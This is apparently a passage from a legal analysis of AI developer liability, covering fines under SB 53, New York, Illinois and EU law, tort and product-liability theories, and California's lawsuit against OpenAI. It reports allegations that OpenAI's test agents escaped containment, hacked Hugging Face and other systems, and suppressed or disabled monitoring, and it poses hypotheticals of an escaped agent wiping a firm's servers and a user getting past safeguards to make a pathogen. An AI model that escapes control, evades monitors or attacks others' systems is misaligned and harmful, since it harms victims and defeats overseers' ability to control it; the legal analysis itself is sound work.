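Suppose a developer could save $20 million by skipping tests that it promised in its framework, and there is a 20% chance that the state finds out and wins a penalty. To deter the developer, the fine must exceed $20 million ÷ 0.2, or $100 million. If fines are capped at $1 million per violation, the expected fine for one violation is only $0.2 million. Even a company certain to be caught would still come out $19 million ahead, so better detection alone would not deter it. At a 20% chance of a penalty, the attorney general would have to prove more than 100 violations, so deterrence depends heavily on how violations are counted.

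If the same company has $20 billion in turnover, the EU can fine it up to $600 million. At the same 20% chance of detection, the expected cost of that fine is $120 million, six times what the company would save. The fine would still deter the company at a 3.4% chance of detection.

These figures overstate the law's deterrent effect because they are based on the company always paying the maximum fine. A court or the Commission may impose less, especially for a first offense, and a case can take years. Detection also requires more than a rumor, because the state must prove the violation. The chance of detection depends on audits, whistleblowers and the other ways regulators learn of failures.

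Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls California's $1 million maximum "a high ceiling for penalties" that is likely to encourage compliance. That is reasonable for duties that cost little to meet. A transparency report might take a few employees a week to write, and no sensible company would risk a $1 million penalty to avoid the work. But if a new model would add 10% to the revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion a year, delaying its release by a week to finish testing would cost about $38 million in sales. The state penalties are therefore weakest when keeping a promise in its framework would delay a company's launch.

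At the signing ceremony for SB 315, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul said of the maximum fine that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

### SB 1047's penalty formula

California considered two larger penalties before settling on $1 million. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. SB 1047 instead based the maximum on the cost of the computing used to train the model, with penalties of up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

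Because SB 1047 set a $100 million cost threshold, its maximum fine for a first violation would normally have been at least $10 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. These fines would have applied to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 instead penalizes developers for failing to make disclosures or keep their promises.

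The table applies the earlier example, a breach that saves $20 million with a 20% chance of detection, to each maximum.

| Penalty for one violation | Maximum | Expected cost | Chance of detection needed to deter the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $20,000 | $4,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.2 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | Even certainty is not enough |
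| SB 53, earlier version | $10 million | $2 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| SB 1047, first violation, $1 billion model | $100 million | $20 million | More than 20% |
| EU AI Act, $20 billion turnover | $600 million | $120 million | More than 3.3% |

Unlike a percentage of turnover, SB 1047's formula would have worked against a laboratory that had spent heavily on training but had no sales. However, training cost is a poor measure of what a company gains by breaking a rule. A profitable developer could earn billions from a model that cost $200 million to train, but its maximum fine for a first violation would have been only $20 million. The penalty would also have shrunk as computing became cheaper. The EU's approach of taking the higher of a fixed sum and a share of turnover handles both kinds of company better.

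### What else deters a developer

The simplest form of Becker's model leaves out most of what a company fears. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, by the law firm Steptoe, mentions a possible loss of public goodwill alongside the penalty. A company might also fear a court order that stops a release, questions from investors, or lawsuits against its directors.

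There is good evidence from other industries that reputation matters, but the effect depends on whom the firm has harmed. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) found that when regulators announced penalties against British firms, the firms lost on average almost nine times as much market value as they paid in penalties. The reputational loss was confined to firms that had wronged their own customers or investors. Similarly, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that when American companies broke environmental laws, their share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties would explain, with little sign of any further loss from damage to their reputations.

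This weakens the argument that reputation can make up for small fines. The victims of a pathogen release or an autonomous cyberattack would mostly be people who do no business with the developer, like the neighbors of a polluting factory. Customers might still leave if they feared that the same model could harm them. A business that keeps its code on a developer's systems, for example, has reason to care whether that developer's agents break into other companies.

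The AI industry's record also supports a modest version of the argument. Pressure other than fines led the major developers to publish safety frameworks before any law required them to, but not all of them did so consistently.

Orders to stop selling a model could deter far more than the state penalties. SB 53 does not expressly let the attorney general seek such an order, though consumer protection law may offer another route. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a quarter of it from Europe, would lose $1.25 billion, about twice the maximum fine, if it lost all its European sales for three months. The Commission would probably hesitate to use this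 power, because businesses that had done nothing wrong would lose access too.

Public companies in the United States must tell investors about material legal proceedings and risks, and investors can sue over misleading statements. These rules may add little to the deterrent effect of a fine. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of $20 billion in revenue, so it would rarely be material by itself, although the incident behind it could be.

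The state penalties fall on the company, so executives face personal liability mainly under other laws. Shareholders can sue directors who ignore serious warnings, and SB 53 makes such warnings harder to deny by requiring large developers to share internal whistleblower reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. But directors rarely pay with their own money. When shareholders sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of the 737 MAX after two of the planes had crashed, insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement reached in 2021.

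### Who enforces, and the record so far

No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports but cannot impose penalties, so the attorney general must win or settle a lawsuit before a developer is fined. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI is still at an early stage.

New York and Illinois cannot have fined anyone yet, because their laws take effect on January 1, 2027. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services and the attorney general's AI unit are preparing for that date. The office, which can impose the $1,000 daily penalty, made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Large developers must register with the office by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates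 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Attorney General Letitia James, who is responsible for enforcing the million-dollar penalties, announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit on November 17. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. The unit will also give technical help to other investigations and work on privacy, online scams, chatbots' responses to suicidal users, and AI-generated intimate images. Those subjects steadily produce victims and complaints, so the unit will have to divide its attention between them and frontier developers. The RAISE Act requires the Department of Financial Services office to consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, but does not require the office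 to pass on every one.

Illinois has a similar division between its emergency agency and its attorney general. Any civil penalties go into a fund connected with the attorney general's office, not to victims. Penalties for violating a framework or missing an audit will have little use before 2028, when those duties begin.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, but had not announced any fines by early December. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

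The Commission must send OpenAI or Anthropic its preliminary findings and let the company respond before fining it over its agents' intrusions. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. OpenAI could also object that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission gained the power to fine on August 2. That objection would be much weaker if the Commission could show that OpenAI's risk assessments were still inadequate after that date. If either company gave misleading answers to the Commission's requests this autumn, the objection would not apply, because that is a separate offense with the same 3% maximum fine.

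## Lawsuits for damages

Civil penalties go to the state, so the victims of an AI failure have to sue for compensation. In the United States, they rely mainly on tort law, which determines when one party must pay for harming another. State judges have developed most of this law case by case. A victim can argue that the developer was careless (negligence), that the model was a defective product (product liability), or that the developer was doing something so dangerous that it should pay for any harm that followed (strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity). According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), only negligence clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

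Two invented cases show how the theories differ. In the weapon case, a man with no scientific training gets past the safeguards of a publicly available model, produces a known pathogen with the model's help, and uses the pathogen to kill 60 people. In the network case, a developer is testing an unreleased agent when it escapes onto the internet and wipes the servers of a shipping firm that has never dealt with the developer. The firm spends $3 million on repairs and loses $20 million in sales. Its customers lose another $50 million because their goods arrive late.

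| Theory | Weapon case | Network case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Possible, but causation may be hard to prove | Good evidence of carelessness, but much of the loss may not count |
| US product liability | Only if the court treats the model as a product | Probably fails, because the developer never sold or distributed the agent |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Unlikely, because the danger came from misuse | Unlikely, though a closer fit |
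| EU Product Liability Directive | Possible for the victims' families | Fails, because companies cannot claim |

### Duty and reasonable care

In a negligence case, the plaintiff (the person suing) must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates for that kind of harm.

Duty is usually easy to establish when someone has suffered physical injury. According to an article in Lawfare, a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have no contract with it. The families in the weapon case could therefore sue even if none of the victims had ever used the model. Judges make exceptions when liability would burden ordinary commerce. For example, Ramakrishnan notes that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid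 driver's licenses.

OpenAI is asking for something similar in Florida, where victims have sued it over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known about the attack in advance and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be much weaker in the weapon case, because developers test their models for this danger and publish the results, which makes it hard to claim that the crime was unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

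Breach means a failure to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Omitting a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose $5 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million. That is twice the cost of the testing, so a developer that skips it is careless.

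The same test applies to each additional precaution. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer can choose among three safety programs. They cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million, and leave the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe at 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% respectively. Moving from the second program to the third costs another $150 million but prevents 0.004 × $200 billion, or $800 million, in expected harm. A developer that stopped at the $50 million program would therefore be careless.

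In a real case nobody would know these percentages. The $5 million of testing is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.05 percentage points, so the verdict could depend on whether the true reduction is 0.1 points or 0.04. Experience cannot settle that, because reliably detecting a drop in the chance of disaster from 2% to 1.9% would take roughly 300,000 releases with the testing and 300,000 without it. Laboratory tests can show that a safeguard blocks more dangerous requests, but an expert witness would still have to guess how many attacks that prevents.

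Juries therefore tend to rely on evidence that is easier to judge, such as warnings the company ignored or promises it broke. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week so it could launch a model a day before Google's Gemini. A jury can decide whether that was careless without estimating a probability. A published safety framework can help plaintiffs in the same way, because a company's violation of its own safety rules is evidence of negligence, though not conclusive.

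The best evidence in the network case would be that the developer already had a cheap precaution and did not use it, as when OpenAI left monitors off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Showing that other developers were equally lax would not be a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry did not either.

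### When nobody can explain what the model did

A plaintiff may know exactly what a model did but not which decision in its training or testing was careless, and the developer may not know either. Courts have long let juries infer carelessness from an accident that does not normally happen without it, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window onto a passerby. This doctrine, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), helps plaintiffs who cannot identify the careless act.

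Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for models that clearly malfunction, for instance by encouraging a user to die by suicide or doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The plaintiff could win without further evidence that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Either version would help the shipping firm a great deal. The families in the weapon case would benefit less, because the model did what its user asked, and people sometimes get past even careful developers' safeguards.

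Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The plaintiff must still prove carelessness and causation.

### Causation, intervening crime and Section 230

The families in the weapon case must show that the attack would probably not have succeeded without the developer's carelessness. Suppose the attacker had a 10% chance of success on his own and a 15% chance with the model's help. Out of every 15 successful attacks, 10 would have happened anyway, so the chance that a given attack needed the model's help is one in three. Courts require more than one in two, so the families would lose. To win on statistics alone, they would have to show that the model more than doubled the attacker's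 chances. That is plausible for a novice but much less so for a trained biologist. The attacker's chat history would matter more than any statistic, because it could show where he was stuck and how the model helped him get past the problem.

The developer would also argue that the attacker, not the company, caused the deaths. Courts once tended to accept that a deliberate crime relieved an earlier careless party of liability. Under the modern rule, the defendant can still be liable if the risk of that crime is what made its conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can owe damages to a tenant attacked by an intruder. Safeguards against weapons exist because of criminals, so a developer that carelessly weakened them should not escape liability when a criminal takes advantage.

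How far developers' liability extends is unsettled. In the Florida State cases, OpenAI argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Ramakrishnan rejects the view that developers should never be liable for misuse, but accepts that judges may need to limit developers' duty. A model that teaches coding well will eventually teach someone who uses the skill to steal, and few people would want its developer to be automatically liable for that theft.

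Section 230, a federal law from 1996, could be another obstacle. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided, so a social network is generally not liable for a user's defamatory post. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer is probably at least partly responsible for creating them, and the protection should not apply. The developer's claim to protection is strongest when the chatbot only quotes a web page. It would be weak in the weapon case if the model had diagnosed the attacker's mistakes and suggested corrections. Section 230 would not matter in the network case, because the shipping firm is complaining about deleted files, not anything the developer published.

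### Losses that are only financial

The shipping firm has good evidence of carelessness but may recover little. Negligence law protects people's bodies and property, but it compensates purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. California's supreme court applied this rule in 2019 to a huge gas leak near Los Angeles that drove thousands of residents from their homes. Local businesses lost customers but could not recover the lost income, because the gas had not damaged their property.

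The shipping firm's customers would probably lose their $50 million claim for the same reason. The firm's own claim depends on whether wiped data counts as damaged property, and courts disagree about that. If it does, the firm can probably recover the cost of repairs and its lost sales. A company would have a harder case if an agent only copied its data, as in much of the Hugging Face intrusion, because the original data would still be there.

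The rule is meant to stop one mistake from producing unlimited claims, which is sensible, but it can leave a victim with no remedy for something that would plainly be unlawful if a person had done it. A human hacker who broke into the firm would owe damages for an intentional tort. An AI agent cannot commit a tort because it is not a legal person, and its developer may not have intended the break-in. Ramakrishnan therefore argues that courts should extend the duty of care to financial loss when an agent's actions closely resemble a crime or an intentional tort.

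Plaintiffs can also sue under computer crime laws. California's lets the owner of a computer sue anyone who knowingly accesses it without permission and causes a loss. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under that law over the Hugging Face intrusion. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

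LASST's hardest task will be to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The complaint alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The warning signs in May support part of that allegation. But OpenAI could have known that agents had reached the internet without knowing that they were inside Hugging Face's systems, and it says it made that connection only on July 20. LASST also did not own the computers, so a victory would not compensate Hugging Face.

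### Whether a model is a product

Product liability law focuses on the thing sold rather than on the seller's conduct. Manufacturing defects, where one unit comes out wrong, rarely matter for a model because every copy is the same. Plaintiffs are more likely to claim a defect in design or in warnings. Some courts call a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Raine's parents make this argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Other courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost, which is close to the test for negligence.

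For a product liability claim to succeed, the court has to accept that the model is a product. Courts have traditionally treated software as a service, and Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly resolved the question. The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with a chatbot on the Character.AI app for months, died by suicide. The judge refused to dismiss her product liability claims.

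Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) emphasizes that the judge rejected the company's argument that software can never be a product, and Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* also presents the case as evidence of a shift. But Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. This more cautious reading is safer, because the ruling was preliminary and the judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, before trial.

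The distinction between design and ideas would be central to the weapon case. The families would argue that the defect was a missing or inadequate filter, and the developer would reply that their complaint was really about information. A warning label would not help either side's case, since a murderer would ignore it.

California's courts have not settled the matter either. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users, but the court declined to extend product liability to the platforms. That case was about social media, but it shows that a plaintiff can win a negligence claim over a dangerous design without proving that software is a product.

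A larger group of cases may produce a clearer answer. California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is a February 3 order bringing together suits against OpenAI from around the state. The twelve suits, according to the National Law Review's count, allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That decision concerned the overlap with the state cases, not whether ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI disputes in the Florida State litigation. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five new private complaints in one week of October.

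Even a clear ruling that models are products would not help the shipping firm. Product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and the developer had done neither with its unreleased agent.

### The argument for strict liability

American courts impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, describes these as uncommon activities that can create large risks for others even when the people doing them are careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category. The argument, which Weil also makes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), runs roughly as follows:

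1. Training and deploying frontier models puts people at risk who have no dealings with the developer.
2. A developer that does not have to pay for those risks will take too many of them.
3. Negligence makes a developer pay only when a victim can prove that it was careless.
4. The developer is better placed than a court to decide which precautions are worthwhile, and whether to release a model at all.
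5. The law should therefore make the developer pay for the harm its models cause, however careful it was.

The third premise is the strongest. Suppose a developer takes every precaution a court could reasonably demand, and a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster remains. Negligence law leaves that expected loss of $100 million with the potential victims. Under strict liability the developer would bear it, so it would have a reason to fund any research that could remove the risk for less than $100 million. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the two main weaknesses in current law as the need to prove negligence and the limited availability of punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own losses.

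Critics mostly attack the second premise. A developer that has to pay for all the harm its model does still receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a model would bring society $100 million in benefits and cause $40 million in expected harm, and the developer would keep $30 million of the benefits. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it would cancel the release, even though society would have gained $60 million overall.

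The classic argument for making the owners of dangerous machines pay for the damage they cause comes from *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case in which sparks from a steam engine set fire to a haystack. The judge said that if such a machine cannot earn enough to pay for its damage, "it is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". This reasoning works poorly when much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, because the machine's earnings then understate its value. Weil proposes that governments subsidize the beneficial kinds of AI directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a model responds to a particular question. A developer that is liable whenever someone misuses information about safe doses of a medicine will train its model to refuse such questions, however large its subsidy.

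This is a good objection to strict liability for everything a model does, but a weaker one to a narrow rule for catastrophic abilities. Few people need a chatbot's help to make a pathogen, so society loses little if developers become too cautious about it. But it is hard to decide which abilities the rule should cover. A model that can attack a power grid on its own is surely dangerous, but one that finds flaws in complicated software is a harder case, because defenders need it too. Ramakrishnan argues that courts could decide only by weighing the risks against the reasons for releasing the model, as they already do in negligence cases.

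Strict liability would spare courts from estimating what a precaution was worth, but victims would still have to prove causation. Developers also cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, which makes the risk hard to insure. But victims cannot foresee those uses either, and they did not choose to release the model.

Strict liability would burden open-weight developers most. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and charge customers enough to cover expected damages. A developer that gives away its weights can do neither, and it cannot recall them. Supporters of strict liability could reply that this lack of control is why such releases are dangerous. But published weights also let outside researchers study a model and help defenders find software flaws. Strict liability takes no account of those benefits, so it could prevent good releases as easily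 as bad ones.

Judges would have trouble adopting Weil's proposal unless a legislature set aside the existing limits on the rule. They have generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, because the danger comes from improper use. The families in the weapon case would lose for the same reason. The shipping firm has a better argument, since the developer was running the dangerous activity. But the rule applies only if a serious risk remains even when everyone is careful, and better isolation and monitoring might well have contained the agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, also excludes activities in common use, so the firm's argument becomes weaker as more companies build such models.

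### The EU Product Liability Directive

American courts disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly includes software in its definition. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from December 9 to close a gap between the new directive and the 1985 directive it replaces. The old rules still apply to a model that went on sale in November 2026.

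An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable uses and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect and its causal link to the damage. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If there is a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes causation. A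 claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect or a causal link needs to show only that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Families in the weapon case would have a better chance under these rules than in most American courts. The attacker's crime would not reduce the developer's liability if a defect in the model also contributed to the deaths. The families could ask for the developer's test results, which might show that it knew how easily people got past its safeguards. They might also argue that the model should be presumed defective if the developer breached Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers to reduce systemic risk. A court would first have to decide whether Article 55 is a product safety rule.

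The developer's best defense would be that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense could matter a lot for models whose abilities surprise their developers. Member states may remove it for particular kinds of products.

The shipping firm cannot claim compensation under the directive, which covers only natural persons and excludes damage to property or data used purely for professional purposes. An individual hurt by the escaped agent might also be unable to recover damages, because a developer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. A test on American computers probably would not count as either, as under the EU AI Act.

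Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption protects a hobbyist, but probably not a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers. Anyone who substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and then supplies it to others is liable as a manufacturer.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for cases the directive does not cover. This law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims prove negligence by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and a presumption that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European shipping firm would therefore have to rely on its own country's negligence law.

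### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would classify every AI system as a product under federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even after taking "all possible care".

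The bill addresses several problems that victims face. It counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer could not disclaim responsibility for them as accidents. A court could infer a defect from the circumstances without proof of exactly what went wrong. Strict liability would extend to reasonably foreseeable misuse. This would help the families in the weapon case, although they would still have to prove that the model was defective. A developer would escape strict liability if a substantial modification was the only cause of the harm, unless the developer should have anticipated the modification. An open-weight developer that knows people routinely remove safeguards might therefore remain liable.

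The shipping firm might have no right to sue under the bill, even though the bill's definition of harm includes financial injury. The clause on who can bring a case lists the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies, although the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". Strict liability also depends on the product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, and an agent in an internal test has not been sold or distributed.

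States could keep their own stronger protections, because the bill would override only state laws that conflict with it. It would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, as long as the victim sued afterward. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that covering past harm raises questions of fairness and due process. The bill has not left the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

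## Suits by state attorneys general

A state attorney general can sue over an AI failure even if the state has lost nothing. This avoids several obstacles private victims face, such as having to show that wiped data counts as damaged property. Attorneys general rely mainly on broad laws against unfair or deceptive business practices and on the old law of public nuisance. These laws have no computing or revenue thresholds, so they can apply to failures the new AI statutes leave out.

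California's emergency agency considered the Hugging Face intrusion a catastrophic failure. In early August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The states wrote that OpenAI may have violated "consumer protection and data-privacy statutes", City & State PA (2026) reported. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced an inquiry under that state's consumer protection laws later that month.

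### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. The title page does not cite SB 53, and neither *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) nor *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a claim under it.

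Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them with too little supervision, in an environment with flaws the agents could exploit. OpenAI allegedly removed safeguards for these tests while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information, and that the company broke its internal policies.

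According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret, because a loss of control could be anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to a break-in. Boone also alleges that OpenAI reported in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

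The state wants four things from the court:

- an abatement order, which makes a defendant remove a hazard or pay for its removal;
- an injunction, which makes a defendant stop or change what it is doing, on pain of contempt of court;
- civil penalties;
- the surrender of any profits that came from the risky practices.

The last of these was once difficult to get under the Unfair Competition Law, but a 2023 statute lets the attorney general seek it.

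OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions.

The argument that other laboratories have the same problem has some basis, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed intrusions by their own models. But it is a weak legal defense, because a business cannot excuse an unfair practice or a nuisance by showing that its competitors do the same. It is stronger as a policy argument, because if the whole industry has the problem, an order against one company will solve only part of it.

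### Unfair competition

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The state can win by proving any one of the three.

A practice is *unlawful* if it violates another law. The state could rely on SB 53 here, for example by proving that OpenAI broke its published safety framework, or on California's computer crime law. When Bonta sued the genetic testing company 23andMe over stolen DNA data, he relied on two privacy statutes as well as the Unfair Competition Law, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ DNA Data*. If Bonta's office had been confident that OpenAI violated SB 53, it would have had good reason to put that law on the title page too, because one violation can cost OpenAI $1 million. The law's absence there suggests, but does not prove, that the office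 thought an SB 53 claim would be harder to win.

A practice can be *unfair* even if no other law forbids it. California courts have used at least three tests for this in consumer cases and have not settled on one:

- whether the harm outweighs the practice's usefulness;
- whether the practice offends a policy found in an existing law;
- whether it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that no benefit outweighs.

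OpenAI has a respectable argument on the balancing test. Testing a model without its filters shows a developer what the model could do in the wrong hands, and safety researchers want developers to find that out before release. But even if such tests are useful, the state can compare the test OpenAI ran with the same test under proper monitoring, which would have kept nearly all of the benefit. This comparison looks bad for OpenAI because the company itself found that its reasoning monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

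A practice is *fraudulent* if it is likely to deceive members of the public. This is much easier to prove than ordinary fraud, because the state does not have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, that anyone believed the statement, or that anyone lost money. But the state must identify particular statements and show that they were misleading. A promise of constant oversight would be a good candidate, since OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the evaluations in question. OpenAI would probably reply that its statements were general descriptions of its aims. As with safety frameworks, a company takes on less legal risk when its promises are vague.

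#### Counting violations

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. A penalty is mandatory for each act of unfair competition, as the California Attorney General noted in a complaint against the carmaker Hyundai, but the judge chooses the amount. The total therefore depends almost entirely on what the judge counts as a violation.

| What the judge counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
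|---|---|---|
| Each alleged loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each hacking action in the July attack | 17,600 | $44 million |
| Each person who received a misleading statement, if there were 10 million | 10,000,000 | $25 billion |

A judge is unlikely to award anything close to the last figure, because the law requires judges to consider the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's assets. But in 2020 a California judge found that Johnson & Johnson had deceptively marketed pelvic mesh implants and ordered it to pay about $344 million, or $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations. An appeals court upheld $302 million of that in 2022. The fraudulent branch could therefore cost OpenAI far more than SB 53, even though SB 53 was written for companies like it.

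#### Whether SB 53 blocks the claim

OpenAI could argue that California's legislature deliberately kept its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, narrow, and that courts shouldn't add to it. The state's supreme court addressed a similar argument in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). It held that a business is safe from an unfair competition claim if another law actually permits its conduct or bars the claim, but not merely because no other law forbids the conduct. SB 53 doesn't authorize anyone to run poorly contained tests, and it says that its duties add to those under other laws. The argument should fail, though a judge might still treat the legislature's caution as a reason to limit the remedy.

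### Public nuisance

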